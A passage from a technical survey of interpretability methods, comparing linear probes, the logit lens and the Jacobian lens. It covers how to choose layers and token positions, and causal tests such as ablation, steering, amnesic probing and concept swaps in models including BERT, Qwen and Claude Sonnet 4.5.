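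*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) used 520 lists of different common words. On the lists that a model counted wrongly, probes recovered the true length 85–96% of the time, depending on the model, against about 7% with shuffled labels. However, a probe trained on lists of up to 10 items predicted about 10 for every longer list and got none of them right, so it had not learned a count direction that continues past the training range.

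### Late suppression

A model may sometimes encode the correct answer in a format that the output layer can read, but a later layer then overrides it. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that this happens with questions such as how many *p*'s are in "apple". They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on words for which the answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to nearly every question.

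For each letter, the team trained a linear probe at three positions to predict how often the letter occurs. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was over 90% accurate in the early layers when counting the letter in a single token. When counting it in the whole word, accuracy was reliably above 80% at the word's last token but consistently below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Some information is therefore lost on the way to the answer position, before any suppression in the last layers.

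Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks, because the probe couldn't have memorized the labels of the test words, none of which appeared in the training data. But the probe could still have relied on properties that correlate with the number of *i*'s in a word. Words with three *i*'s are usually longer than words with one, and often have endings such as "-ibility". A probe trained only on each word's length and ending would show how much these cues explain.

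The evidence for suppression comes mainly from the logit lens. The team subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the model's answer and found that the difference grew in the late layers. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads added about 9 percentage points to this difference and the feedforward network added another 8.

But the team measured this difference only on prompts that the model got wrong, where it has to end up positive. The difference would also grow if the model settled on "1" late in the network and the correct count had never been ahead. Demonstrating suppression requires finding a layer where the correct answer leads and a later one where it falls behind. When the team copied activations from one run into another, one late attention head made the correct answer less likely, which supports their account, but only for that head.

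Venkatesh found the required pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, which answers 14 when asked to count ten repetitions of "apple". The lens shows 14 at layers 22 and 23, then the correct 10 at layers 24 and 25, until the feedforward network at layer 26 restores 14. Llama-3.2-1B provides weaker evidence, because a late feedforward network changes the lens's top number from 12 to 8, both wrong. The probe's R² stays high at that layer, which suggests that the network leaves the count intact and writes a stronger wrong answer along directions that the output layer reads.

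If one component suppresses the correct answer, weakening or reversing that component's output should reduce errors. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of a late feedforward network by −0.5. This corrected 20–25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. On Qwen, the change fixed 84 wrong answers but broke 182 correct ones. The late layers clearly affect these errors, but suppression by a single component does not fully explain them.

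### Information at other positions

The position explanation is easy to overlook because information about a count moves between positions in the text as the model runs. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) traces this movement in a Qwen and a Gemma model. Replacing the activations at the items to be counted had a large effect at layer 1, but less than a 5% effect after layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma. Attention heads at the answer position collect the information. Disabling those heads changed the count by 54.5% in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads in the same layers. A probe on the items in a late layer may therefore read a count that no longer affects the answer.

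Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found a similar split in six open models. Editing the count that a linear readout found at the last token didn't change the answer in any of them, but shifting the count across the item positions at middle depth changed the answer in three.

### Gaps that close in later layers

In other cases, the logit lens also finds the answer, but at a later layer than the probe. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B analogy problems. Each prompt describes two groups of invented entities with the same relations among them, and the model has to name an entity's counterpart in the other group. Both the lens and a linear probe came to favour the right answer as the activations of matching entities moved closer together, but the probe typically did so at an earlier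 layer.

The simplest reading is that the middle layers hold the answer in a format that later layers convert for output, so the logit lens shows it later than the probe does. A tuned lens or a Jacobian lens could test this. If either shows the answer as early as the probe does, the later layers probably perform the conversion. But the comparison doesn't control for shortcuts, so the probe may detect the answer earlier partly because of cues in the options.

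Garcia tried something similar for counting, with an affine map from each layer to the final activation. Decoding the map's output with the digit rows gave 25% accuracy on four possible counts, which is chance. This fits the claim that the later layers never convert the count properly. But reading the intermediate layers directly gave 45.8%, so the map may have been a poor fit.

A delay can also arise because the two readouts have different targets. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) tests models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The probe predicts the direction of motion, while the lens has to favour the letter of the correct option. The paper interprets a gap between the two as motion information that the model has not yet aligned with the answer letters. But matching a direction to a letter is a further reasoning step, so the gap need not come from the format of the motion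 information.

### Nonlinear encoding

If a linear probe recovers information that the logit lens misses, nonlinear encoding can't be the reason the lens missed it. Nonlinear encoding is a possible explanation only when the probe is nonlinear, and even then the difference in results isn't enough to establish it.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) places a small nonlinear network before the output layer, measures the accuracy, and subtracts the plain logit lens's accuracy. The paper treats a large difference as a sign of nonlinear encoding. However, the network can also learn a simple rotation, so the difference will be just as large if an activation stores the answer linearly along a direction that the output layer doesn't use.

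The same ambiguity affects Nadaf's study of steering without decodability. A two-layer nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases that the logit lens had missed, and Nadaf concludes that the information in those cases was encoded nonlinearly. His tuned lens had closed almost none of the gaps, but it could only rescale and shift each coordinate, not rotate the activations. His conclusion would follow only if a linear probe also failed on the same activations.

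The nonlinear probes had the right colour of an object in their top ten predictions over 82% of the time, but his control task showed that they were relying on how common each colour was as an answer.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result in some further measurement.

| Explanation for the gap | Measurement | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The output layer ignores the direction | Train a linear classifier on the final activation at the answer position | It succeeds where the model's own output rows fail |
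| The information is at another position | Apply both readouts at the answer position | The probe loses its advantage |
| The encoding is nonlinear | Compare a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations, with a control task | Only the nonlinear probe succeeds, and it passes the control |
| A later layer suppresses the answer | Follow the lens through the layers, then disable the component where the answer changes | The correct answer leads, loses, and returns when the component is off |
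| The probe learned a shortcut | Test the probe on examples in which the suspected cue and the property disagree | Its predictions follow the cue |

It makes sense to check position first, because doing so requires no new data and can remove the gap. The shortcut test should come next, because the remaining explanations all assume that the probe reads the property itself. This test is the hardest to finish, since it covers only the cues that someone has thought of.

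More than one explanation can be true at once. In Qwen2.5-3B, information about letters is partly lost before it reaches the answer position, and the last layers may then favour "1" over whatever remains. New output rows would not completely fix either problem.

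## Choosing which layers and token positions to read

A 36-layer model produces 7,200 activations for a 200-token text, and a probe usually reads only one of them. The choice matters because a property that is easy to detect at one position can seem absent at another. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal et al., 2026) tested whether linear probes could read a word's length from the activations of 16 open models. When the probes read the position of the word itself, in a sentence that asked nothing about the word, they were only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than a baseline given only which letters the word contains. When they read the position where the model has to state the word's length, after three worked examples, they were 38.3 points more accurate than the baseline.

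### Sweeps and selection bias

The most thorough approach is a sweep, which trains a probe at every layer, and sometimes at every position, and keeps the best one. Sweeping only the layers can take little compute. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the activations over tokens and computes the difference of class means at all 32 layers, which needs no iterative training.

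However, choosing the best of many probes inflates the chosen probe's score. Suppose 30 probes guess at random on 100 yes-or-no test examples, so that each has an expected accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 30 will score about 60%. The inflation is usually smaller in a real sweep over layers, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes make similar errors. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) describes the general problem. Selecting a model by a noisy score can cause overfitting, just as training can.

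Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the inflation in models of brain recordings by choosing each model's best layer twice, once by its test score and once by its score on separate validation data. Choosing on test data raised the reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output layer when chosen on test data but did worse when chosen on validation data. Small test sets probably contributed, since one of the three benchmarks tested on recordings from only four people. In Acharya and colleagues' study, which had 800 examples per task, taking the best of 12 layers added at most 0.019.

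The remedy is to choose the layer using data that is not used for the final score. If there are too few examples for a separate validation set, a researcher can use nested cross-validation. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) does this with 444 programming tasks, using a probe that reads the last token of the prompt to predict whether Qwen3-4B will solve the task.

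1. Set aside a random fifth of the tasks as a test set.
2. Divide the rest into five parts. For each layer and penalty strength, train on four parts and score on the fifth, rotating through all five.
3. Retrain the best combination on all the tasks outside the test set and score it once on the test set.
4. Repeat with 50 different random splits and average the test scores.

The average AUROC was 0.881. Layer 30 scored highest most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits. All eight layers tested, from 29 to 36, had nearly the same cross-validated score (0.873–0.878), so the highest-scoring layer depended largely on the split. These results don't show that the model stores this information specifically at layer 30. The two shallowest layers tested accounted for the highest score in 29 of the 50 splits, so an even better layer may lie below the range that Di Cicco tested.

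### The middle-layer rule

A common shortcut is to skip the sweep and read a layer near the middle of the model. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for this in *Layer by Layer*. They used each layer's activations as summaries of texts in 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and ranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They argue that intermediate layers have discarded low-level noise but still retain enough information, while the last layer can become too specialized in the training objective.

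This comparison is between the best of many layers and a single fixed layer. The gain is smaller when the layer is chosen in advance. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, probed nine language models on 24 classification tasks. Reading the residual stream at 60% of the model's depth beat reading the last layer in eight of the nine models, but by at most 1.3 percentage points.

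They gained more, 2.0 to 3.5 points in each of the nine models, by reading the normalized copy of the stream that enters the feedforward network at the same depth. Normalization may help because the probe reads an average over all tokens, which a few tokens with very large activations could otherwise dominate. But Odonnat and colleagues chose 60% after seeing these models' test scores, so the rule may work less well on a new model.

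The best depth also varies with the property and the model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in seven sizes of Qwen2.5, and the best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. For detecting hallucinations, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a best depth of 9% in GPT-2 Small, 25% in Pythia-6.9B and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that bias probes on GPT-2 Small and BERT often worked best at layer 1 or 2, probably because particular words reveal the bias and early layers represent individual words most clearly.

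Avoiding the last layer is a safer rule than choosing the middle one, but it has exceptions too. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) compared probes that predict whether a model needs an external tool, such as a search engine. Probes on the middle layer performed better than probes on the last layer in four models and worse in two. A probe that read all the layers at once performed better than either in all six models, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96.

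Reading every layer avoids having to choose one, but the probe then has many more weights to fit. Wu and Wei compared a probe on a single activation with one that reads every layer at every token. With 32 labelled examples, the larger probe's AUROC was up to 0.28 lower. It began to outperform the smaller probe only at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the others.

### Fixed positions and pooling

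Researchers usually read activations at the last token of the text, because in a model that reads from left to right, only that position has access to the whole text. But the information may be clearer at another token. Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained linear probes to detect wrong answers in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). The table shows the probes' AUROCs for Mistral-7b-Instruct on three datasets.

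| Position | Trivia | Pronoun resolution | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The exact answer is the part of the response that determines whether the response is correct, such as *Hartford* in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Orgad and colleagues used validation data to choose the layer for each position, so selection bias doesn't explain the differences. Reading the exact answer requires first finding it in the response, which they did by prompting a language model.

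A probe at the end of the question reads activations from before the model has written an answer. It can estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a statement becomes true or false only at a particular word, whose position varies between statements. Existing probes nevertheless made confident predictions at words such as "the" and "of", before the text contained a claim.

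A researcher who doesn't know which position to read can pool the activations across positions, most simply by averaging them. Averaging helps when the information is spread over many positions, but can hurt when only a few carry it. Suppose each of 64 positions has independent noise of the same size. If every position carries the same signal, averaging improves the signal-to-noise ratio eightfold. If only one position carries it, averaging divides the signal by 64 but the noise only by 8, so the ratio falls to an eighth of its value at that position. An average may also reveal something that no single activation contains, as with the animal counts in Qwen3-8B.

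Another option is to learn a weight for each position. Wu and Wei tried this on the last 64 tokens of their true and false statements. With 100 labels, reading only the last token worked best in all three models. With 10,000 labels, learned weights raised the AUROC by 0.025 to 0.046 over reading only the last token.

### Placing a probe with the Jacobian lens

All these methods either need labels for the search or rely on a rule that ignores the property. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, propose using the Jacobian lens, which shows the words an activation tends to push the model towards. They choose a set *V* of tokens related to the property and define the *loudness* of an activation *h* as

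loudness(h) = log Σ_{v ∈ V} p(v | h)

where p(v | h) is the probability that the lens gives to token *v*. For the property "direction of movement", suppose the lens gives *left* a probability of 0.2, *right* 0.1, *up* 0.05 and other direction words nothing. The loudness is then log 0.35, or −1.05. Exchanging the probabilities of *left* and *right* would not change it, so loudness measures how strongly an activation relates to directions, not which direction it favours.

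The team tested the idea on a navigation task from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model receives a square grid as text, with walls, a goal and its own position. It writes out its reasoning and then chooses UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. To label an activation, the team cut the reasoning off at the activation's token and made the model answer immediately. The probe had to predict this answer.

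They picked the layer with the highest average loudness, which was layer 15 in GPT-OSS-20B and layer 27 in Qwen. At that layer, they took the 20 loudest positions in each chain of reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B and the 60 loudest for Qwen. For comparison, they also took two other sets of the same size, one chosen at random and one chosen by loudness under the logit lens. The table shows the balanced accuracy of linear probes on new chains, where chance is 0.25.

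| Model | Training positions | Tested on J-lens positions | Tested on logit-lens positions | Tested on random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | J-lens | 0.800 | 0.689 | 0.609 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Random | 0.751 | 0.698 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | J-lens | 0.503 | 0.430 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Random | 0.432 | 0.421 | 0.347 |

The probes trained on J-lens positions may do best on those positions partly because they were trained on similar activations. But the probes trained on random positions also did best on J-lens positions, without that advantage, so the direction is easier to read there.

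Loud positions might be those where the model has just written a direction word such as "left". When the team removed all direction words and the two tokens on either side of each, accuracy still rose with J-lens loudness in both models. With the logit lens, the trend disappeared in GPT-OSS-20B. But many of the loudest remaining tokens came from coordinates such as "(1,7)->(2,7)", which specify a move as clearly as the word "down". Loud positions may also come later in the reasoning, when the model has mostly settled on a move. Comparing them with random positions at the same stage would test this.

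The labels also depend on what the model would output, so the team trained a second probe to predict whether the goal was to the left or right of the model's position. In GPT-OSS-20B, this probe's accuracy rose from 0.60 in the quietest tenth of tokens to 0.91 in the loudest tenth (chance is 0.5).

The loudest token has a smaller advantage over the end of the sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained and tested on the loudest token of each sentence scored 0.606, while one trained and tested on the final punctuation mark, which can be located without a lens, scored 0.580.

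Probing the loudest layer was not clearly better than probing the middle one. On the J-lens positions in GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes scored 0.800 at the loudest layer, 0.798 at layer 12 of 24 and 0.818 at the best layer, 17. In Qwen, they scored 0.506 at the loudest layer and 0.499 at layer 20 of 40. The choice of token position mattered much more. At every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, probes scored 12 to 16 percentage points higher on loud positions than on random ones.

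### What the lens leaves to the probe

The J-lens can find these positions even when it can't read the direction there. Dimofte and colleagues used it as a classifier by taking whichever of the four action words it scored highest. At the loudest layer, its accuracy was 0.266 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.332 in Qwen, compared with 0.800 and 0.503 for the linear probes. In the middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B, the lens scored DOWN highest at 73–88% of positions, whatever the model was about to choose. Subtracting each word's average score might correct some of this bias.

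This suggests using the lens to choose positions and the probe to extract the value. Because the lens needs no labels, choosing positions this way avoids the selection bias of a sweep, as long as the researcher doesn't revise the word list after seeing the probe's scores. However, the resulting accuracy applies only to positions where the lens gives a strong signal, and a monitor that has to judge every token would do worse. The method also works only for properties that people can describe in single tokens.

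There is only weak evidence that loudness predicts probe performance for more than one property. As a control, the team trained probes to predict what a given cell of the grid contained. Linear probes scored at most 0.303, barely above the chance level of 0.25, so there was little for loudness to predict. They were likely to fail because they received the cell's coordinates as two extra inputs. A linear probe can only add the coordinates' effect to that of the activation, so it can't use them to read a different part of the activation for each cell. The control also showed that loudness for grid words doesn't predict how well a probe can read the direction, which suggests that loud positions aren't just informative in general.

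Dimofte and colleagues call the study a work in progress and plan to test more properties, models and environments. They fitted each J-lens on the model's own reasoning about these grids, so it is unclear whether a lens fitted on ordinary text would find the same positions.

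## Testing whether the model uses the information

A linear probe applies its own weights to an activation, so it gives the same result whether or not later layers use the information. The logit lens applies the model's output weights but skips the layers in between, so it can't show what they do with the activation either. The Jacobian lens accounts for those layers, but only by their average effect over other prompts. To find out whether a model uses some information on a particular prompt, a researcher has to change the activation, run the remaining layers and see whether the output changes.

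### Removing, adding and swapping directions

For a direction *v*, the formulas for ablation and steering are

h_ablated = h − (v·h / v·v) v

h_steered = h + αv

A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts in an activation, such as France and China.

The earlier example with three-number activations shows what the first two tests can establish. In that example, coordinate 1 determines the model's choice between *yes* and *no*. The later layers add half of coordinate 2 to coordinate 1 and ignore coordinate 3. Suppose true statements give the activation (0, 2, 2) and false ones give (0, −2, −2). A probe can read the truth of a statement from either coordinate 2 or coordinate 3. The model assigns *yes* a probability of 88% on true statements and 12% on false ones.

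Removing coordinate 3 from (0, 2, 2) leaves *yes* at 88%, so the model doesn't use that coordinate, even if a probe can read it well. Removing coordinate 2 lowers *yes* to 50%, and adding −4 to it lowers *yes* to 12%, as if the statement were false. A regularized probe would again have the direction (0, 1, 1), and removing that direction also lowers *yes* to 50%. The model therefore uses something along the probe's direction, but half of the probe's weight is on coordinate 3, which has no effect.

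Removing information can leave the output unchanged even if the model uses that information, because the model can store it in two places. If the later layers used whichever of coordinates 2 and 3 was further from zero, removing either one alone would leave *yes* at 88%.

The output can also change even if the model doesn't use the removed information. Directions overlap, so removing one concept can remove part of another. The edited activation may also be *off-distribution*, meaning unlike anything the model normally produces. Suppose coordinate 2 were 12 for true statements and 8 for false ones. Setting it to zero would move a true statement's activation by 12, three times the gap between true and false, and that distance alone might change the output. Setting it to the average of 10 would remove the same information but move each activation by only 2.

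| Test | The output changes as predicted | The output stays the same | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a direction | Later layers depend on something along it | They don't need it here, or they have another copy | Other information goes with it |
| Add a direction | Later layers respond to it | They don't respond at this strength | The activation leaves its normal range |
| Swap two concepts | The output follows the concept that the edit put in | The model doesn't use these directions here | The two directions overlap with those for the answers |

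Random edits of the same size are the usual control. If they do as much damage, the direction itself has explained nothing.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used probes in a causal test of whether BERT uses six linguistic properties when it predicts words. The test edited the activations that enter BERT's word-prediction layer.

Removing a single direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property in what remains. The team therefore repeated three steps:

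1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the probe's directions from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and stop once it does no more than one percentage point better than always choosing the most common label.

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without as many random directions |
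|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predicted where phrases start and end far more accurately than the 59% achieved by always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Part of speech did matter, since removing it hurt performance much more than removing random directions. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no relation to how much removing the property hurt performance.

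Removing grammatical relations from BERT's activations also removed nearly all other information, because it took out 738 of the 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random dimensions cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, and removing the dimensions that encode grammatical relations cut it to 7%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs grammatical relations to predict words, but the difference between 12% and 7% is weak evidence for this.

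They also checked whether the removal had taken out more than the property. They attached the correct tag to each edited activation and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech but to only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had clearly taken out other information too. The retraining itself may account for some of the recovery, because the same procedure raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on intact activations.

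The finding about phrase boundaries is limited because BERT could see the words it was predicting. That is why it got 94% of them right, and it means the test mostly measured whether BERT could recognize a visible word. When the team hid the words, BERT's accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed from its activations. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Information about phrase boundaries therefore seems to help a little when BERT has to guess. The model may also use this information in earlier layers, which an edit at the last layer can't reveal.

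### How BERT uses grammatical number

A better test starts from a task that a model can't do without the property. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used subject-verb agreement. Given "The boy that holds the keys [hidden word] to the movies", BERT succeeds if it gives *goes* a higher probability than *go*. BERT does well on this task, so it must use the subject's grammatical number somewhere, but this doesn't show whether it uses the directions that probes find.

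The 12-layer model had to carry the grammatical number of *boy* to the position of the hidden verb. Lasri and colleagues applied the amnesic procedure at both positions, one layer at a time. Removing number at the noun reduced agreement accuracy only up to layer 8, and removing it at the verb's position reduced accuracy only after layer 9. BERT therefore finishes moving number to the verb's position at around layers 8 and 9.

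A linear probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, including the last few, where removing this information did not affect performance on the task. This is a clear example of information that stays decodable after the model no longer uses it.

Lasri and colleagues also found an accurate probe whose directions made little difference to the model's output. They trained it on nouns and verbs together, and it identified grammatical number nearly perfectly for both. Removing its directions at the hidden verb barely affected agreement, but removing the directions of a probe trained on hidden verbs reduced it. BERT stores number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Removing the verb directions from the noun did no harm either, so such edits probably do not damage BERT in general.

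The team blocked attention between positions to trace how information gets from the noun to the verb. Stopping the verb from attending to the noun in layers 6 to 10 lowered accuracy by about 10%, while stopping every word from attending to the noun lowered it by up to about 40%. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence, where a researcher who edited only the noun and the verb would miss it.

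### Lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders as steering tools

Bhalla and colleagues used their encoder–decoder framework to compare how well different readouts can steer a model. They tried to insert ten topics, including yoga, snow and San Francisco, into the continuations of 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke. An edit counted as successful if the topic's name appeared in the 30 tokens the model generated. Another language model rated the coherence of each text, and its ratings correlated with those of human raters at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

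Edits made with the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time, and those made with the tuned lens about 60%, while the text stayed almost as coherent as normal. Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders needed bigger edits to reach reasonable success rates and had worse trade-offs between success and coherence, even though every probe had classified its test sentences with 100% accuracy.

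Bhalla and colleagues blame the probes' poor results on spurious correlations in the training sentences. Another possible cause is that they steered with the probes' weights, which are reading directions rather than writing directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the steering vectors also did poorly, and those were differences of averages, which are closer to writing directions. For the sparse autoencoders, the team suspects wrong labels. A direction labelled as references to coffee, for instance, sometimes turned out to represent beans.

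The scoring also favors the lenses, because success meant producing a word such as *yoga*, and the logit lens's direction for *yoga* is the one that raises that token's score. The lenses' better results are good evidence that the later layers carry a change along this direction through to the output, but they don't show that the model normally uses the direction when it processes the concept of yoga.

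At high strengths, every steering method made the model repeat itself. The logit lens produced *Yoga* over and over, while an edit with a probe produced "the one and only" in a loop without mentioning yoga. Asking the model to write about the topic balanced success and coherence better than any of the edits. The same was generally true of three harder targets: religious language, gendered language and French. The team couldn't steer towards French with the logit lens because no short list of tokens represents a whole language.

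The edits made with sparse autoencoders were nearly at right angles to those made with the lenses, even when both succeeded. Quite different edits can evidently steer a model towards the same topic, so successful steering doesn't identify the direction the model itself uses to represent a concept.

### Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens

A swap is a more specific test than an ablation because the researcher can predict the new output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a swap that uses two lens vectors. The researcher writes the activation as some amount of each vector plus a remainder at right angles to both, then exchanges the two amounts and leaves the remainder unchanged.

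For example, let the lens vector for *soccer* be (1, 0, 0) and the one for *rugby* be (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (2.3, 0.4, 2) contains 2 units of *soccer* and 0.5 of *rugby*, plus (0, 0, 2). Swapping the amounts gives 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (1.7, 1.6, 2). The dot product with *soccer* falls from 2.3 to 1.7, and the one with *rugby* rises from 1.7 to 2.3. Solving for both amounts together accounts for the overlap between the vectors.

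In the word-choice test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The model chose soccer. After they swapped soccer for rugby in its activations at every token position, it answered "Rugby". They repeated this across 14 categories, always with a replacement that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. They counted a swap as successful if it moved the replacement into the top five.

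Lens vectors are built from their effects on output words, so some success was certain. The team therefore tested whether other directions that represent the same concept work as well. They made a second vector for each concept by recording the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into its best approximation by 16 lens vectors and the remainder, and scaled all the edits to the same size.

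| Direction used for the swap | Replacement reached the top five |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| Lens-aligned part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The lens-aligned part accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. Even the remainder's 5% effect seems to have depended on lens directions. It fell to zero when the team held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, which prevented later layers from writing the concept back into them.

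The part along lens directions has only 6–7% of the variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the remainder. Scaling the two to equal length therefore enlarged it roughly fourfold relative to the remainder. The test shows that a push along lens directions changes which word the model names far more than an equally large push along the remainder, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size. It also covers only naming a concept, and the remainder may well matter for something else.

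A second experiment tested whether inserting a concept would simply make the model say the word. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. They added a lens vector, such as the one for *lightning*, while the model read the question. In most trials the model named the concept, and adding *lightning* did not make it say the word earlier in its reply. The lens-aligned part of a concept vector worked nearly as well as the lens vector, but the rest produced few reports even at several times the strength.

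### Did the swap change the intermediate step?

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the intermediate steps in multihop questions. In "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the intermediate step is *France*. If swapping it for *China* changes the answer from *Paris* to *Beijing*, the natural explanation is that the model first works out the country and then looks up its capital. Nanda considers two other explanations in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*.

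The first is that the model never takes two steps. It might combine a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities, in parallel, and arrive at *Paris* directly. In terms of vectors, suppose that

v_Paris = v_France + v_capital

v_Beijing = v_China + v_capital

Subtracting the first line from the second gives v_Beijing − v_Paris = v_China − v_France. Swapping the countries would then push the activation in the same direction as swapping the capitals, so the answer would change even if the model had never represented the country as a separate step.

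The second explanation is the one that came up in the Qwen replication: the vectors for *France* and *Paris* may simply be similar.

If either explanation were correct, swapping the answers should work at least as well as swapping the intermediate countries. In Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, swapping the intermediates worked significantly better, so Nanda doubts both explanations. The Qwen replication did not show this advantage, so both remain possible for that model.

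He finds some other cases harder to explain away. Changing a planned rhyme in a poem turned "the coming fight" into "the morning light", so the edit also changed the word *before* the rhyme. In another prompt, the model had to repeat or switch its choice between A and B depending on an earlier outcome. The lens showed *repeat* or *switch* at the full stop that ended the user's message, and changing that word there changed which letter the model chose. Neither word resembles "A" or "B", so similarity between vectors can't explain the effect.

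Nanda also expects errors in a lens vector to matter more for interventions than for reading activations. Suppose a lens vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction the model uses. Ablating the lens vector leaves 36% of the concept. Removing all of it requires subtracting 1.25 units of the lens vector for every unit of the concept, which also moves the activation by 0.75 units in an unrelated direction. An ablation can therefore fail because the lens vector was slightly wrong, and a stronger ablation can cause damage unrelated to the concept.

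### Can the logit lens predict where steering works?

Two studies from April 2026 seem to have opposite results. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures the logit lens's accuracy at each layer, meaning how often it ranks the right answer first, and uses the highest accuracy to predict whether steering will work. The steering vector for an answer is the average activation on prompts with that answer minus the average on other prompts. Across 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, the rank correlation between lens accuracy and the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models.

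If the output layer is roughly linear, adding a vector *d* to an activation adds about W_U · norm(d) to the logits. Steering the model this way raises a token's score if *d* points along that token's row of the unembedding matrix, and high lens accuracy indicates that answers already lie along those rows. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 of 26 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13, where the lens's accuracy was zero.

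A trained probe classified answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering had no effect in the early layers. The probe's accuracy therefore didn't help in choosing which layer to steer.

Some of the correlation comes from concepts for which both the lens and steering fail. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was only 0.50 to 0.52 on two of the smaller models, though it was 0.84 to 0.93 on three others. Some concepts were exceptions to the correlation. The lens read grammatical gender half the time, but steering towards *she* had little effect because the model already gave that word a probability of about 0.4. For odd and even numbers, the lens was right 27% of the time, but the steering vector didn't point towards the token *odd*.

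In the other study, Nadaf steered models with function vectors. Each vector is the average activation on prompts with five worked examples minus the average on the same prompts without examples. He tested 12 tasks on six models and counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. He counted the lens as successful if the answer's first token was among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at some layer.

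| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

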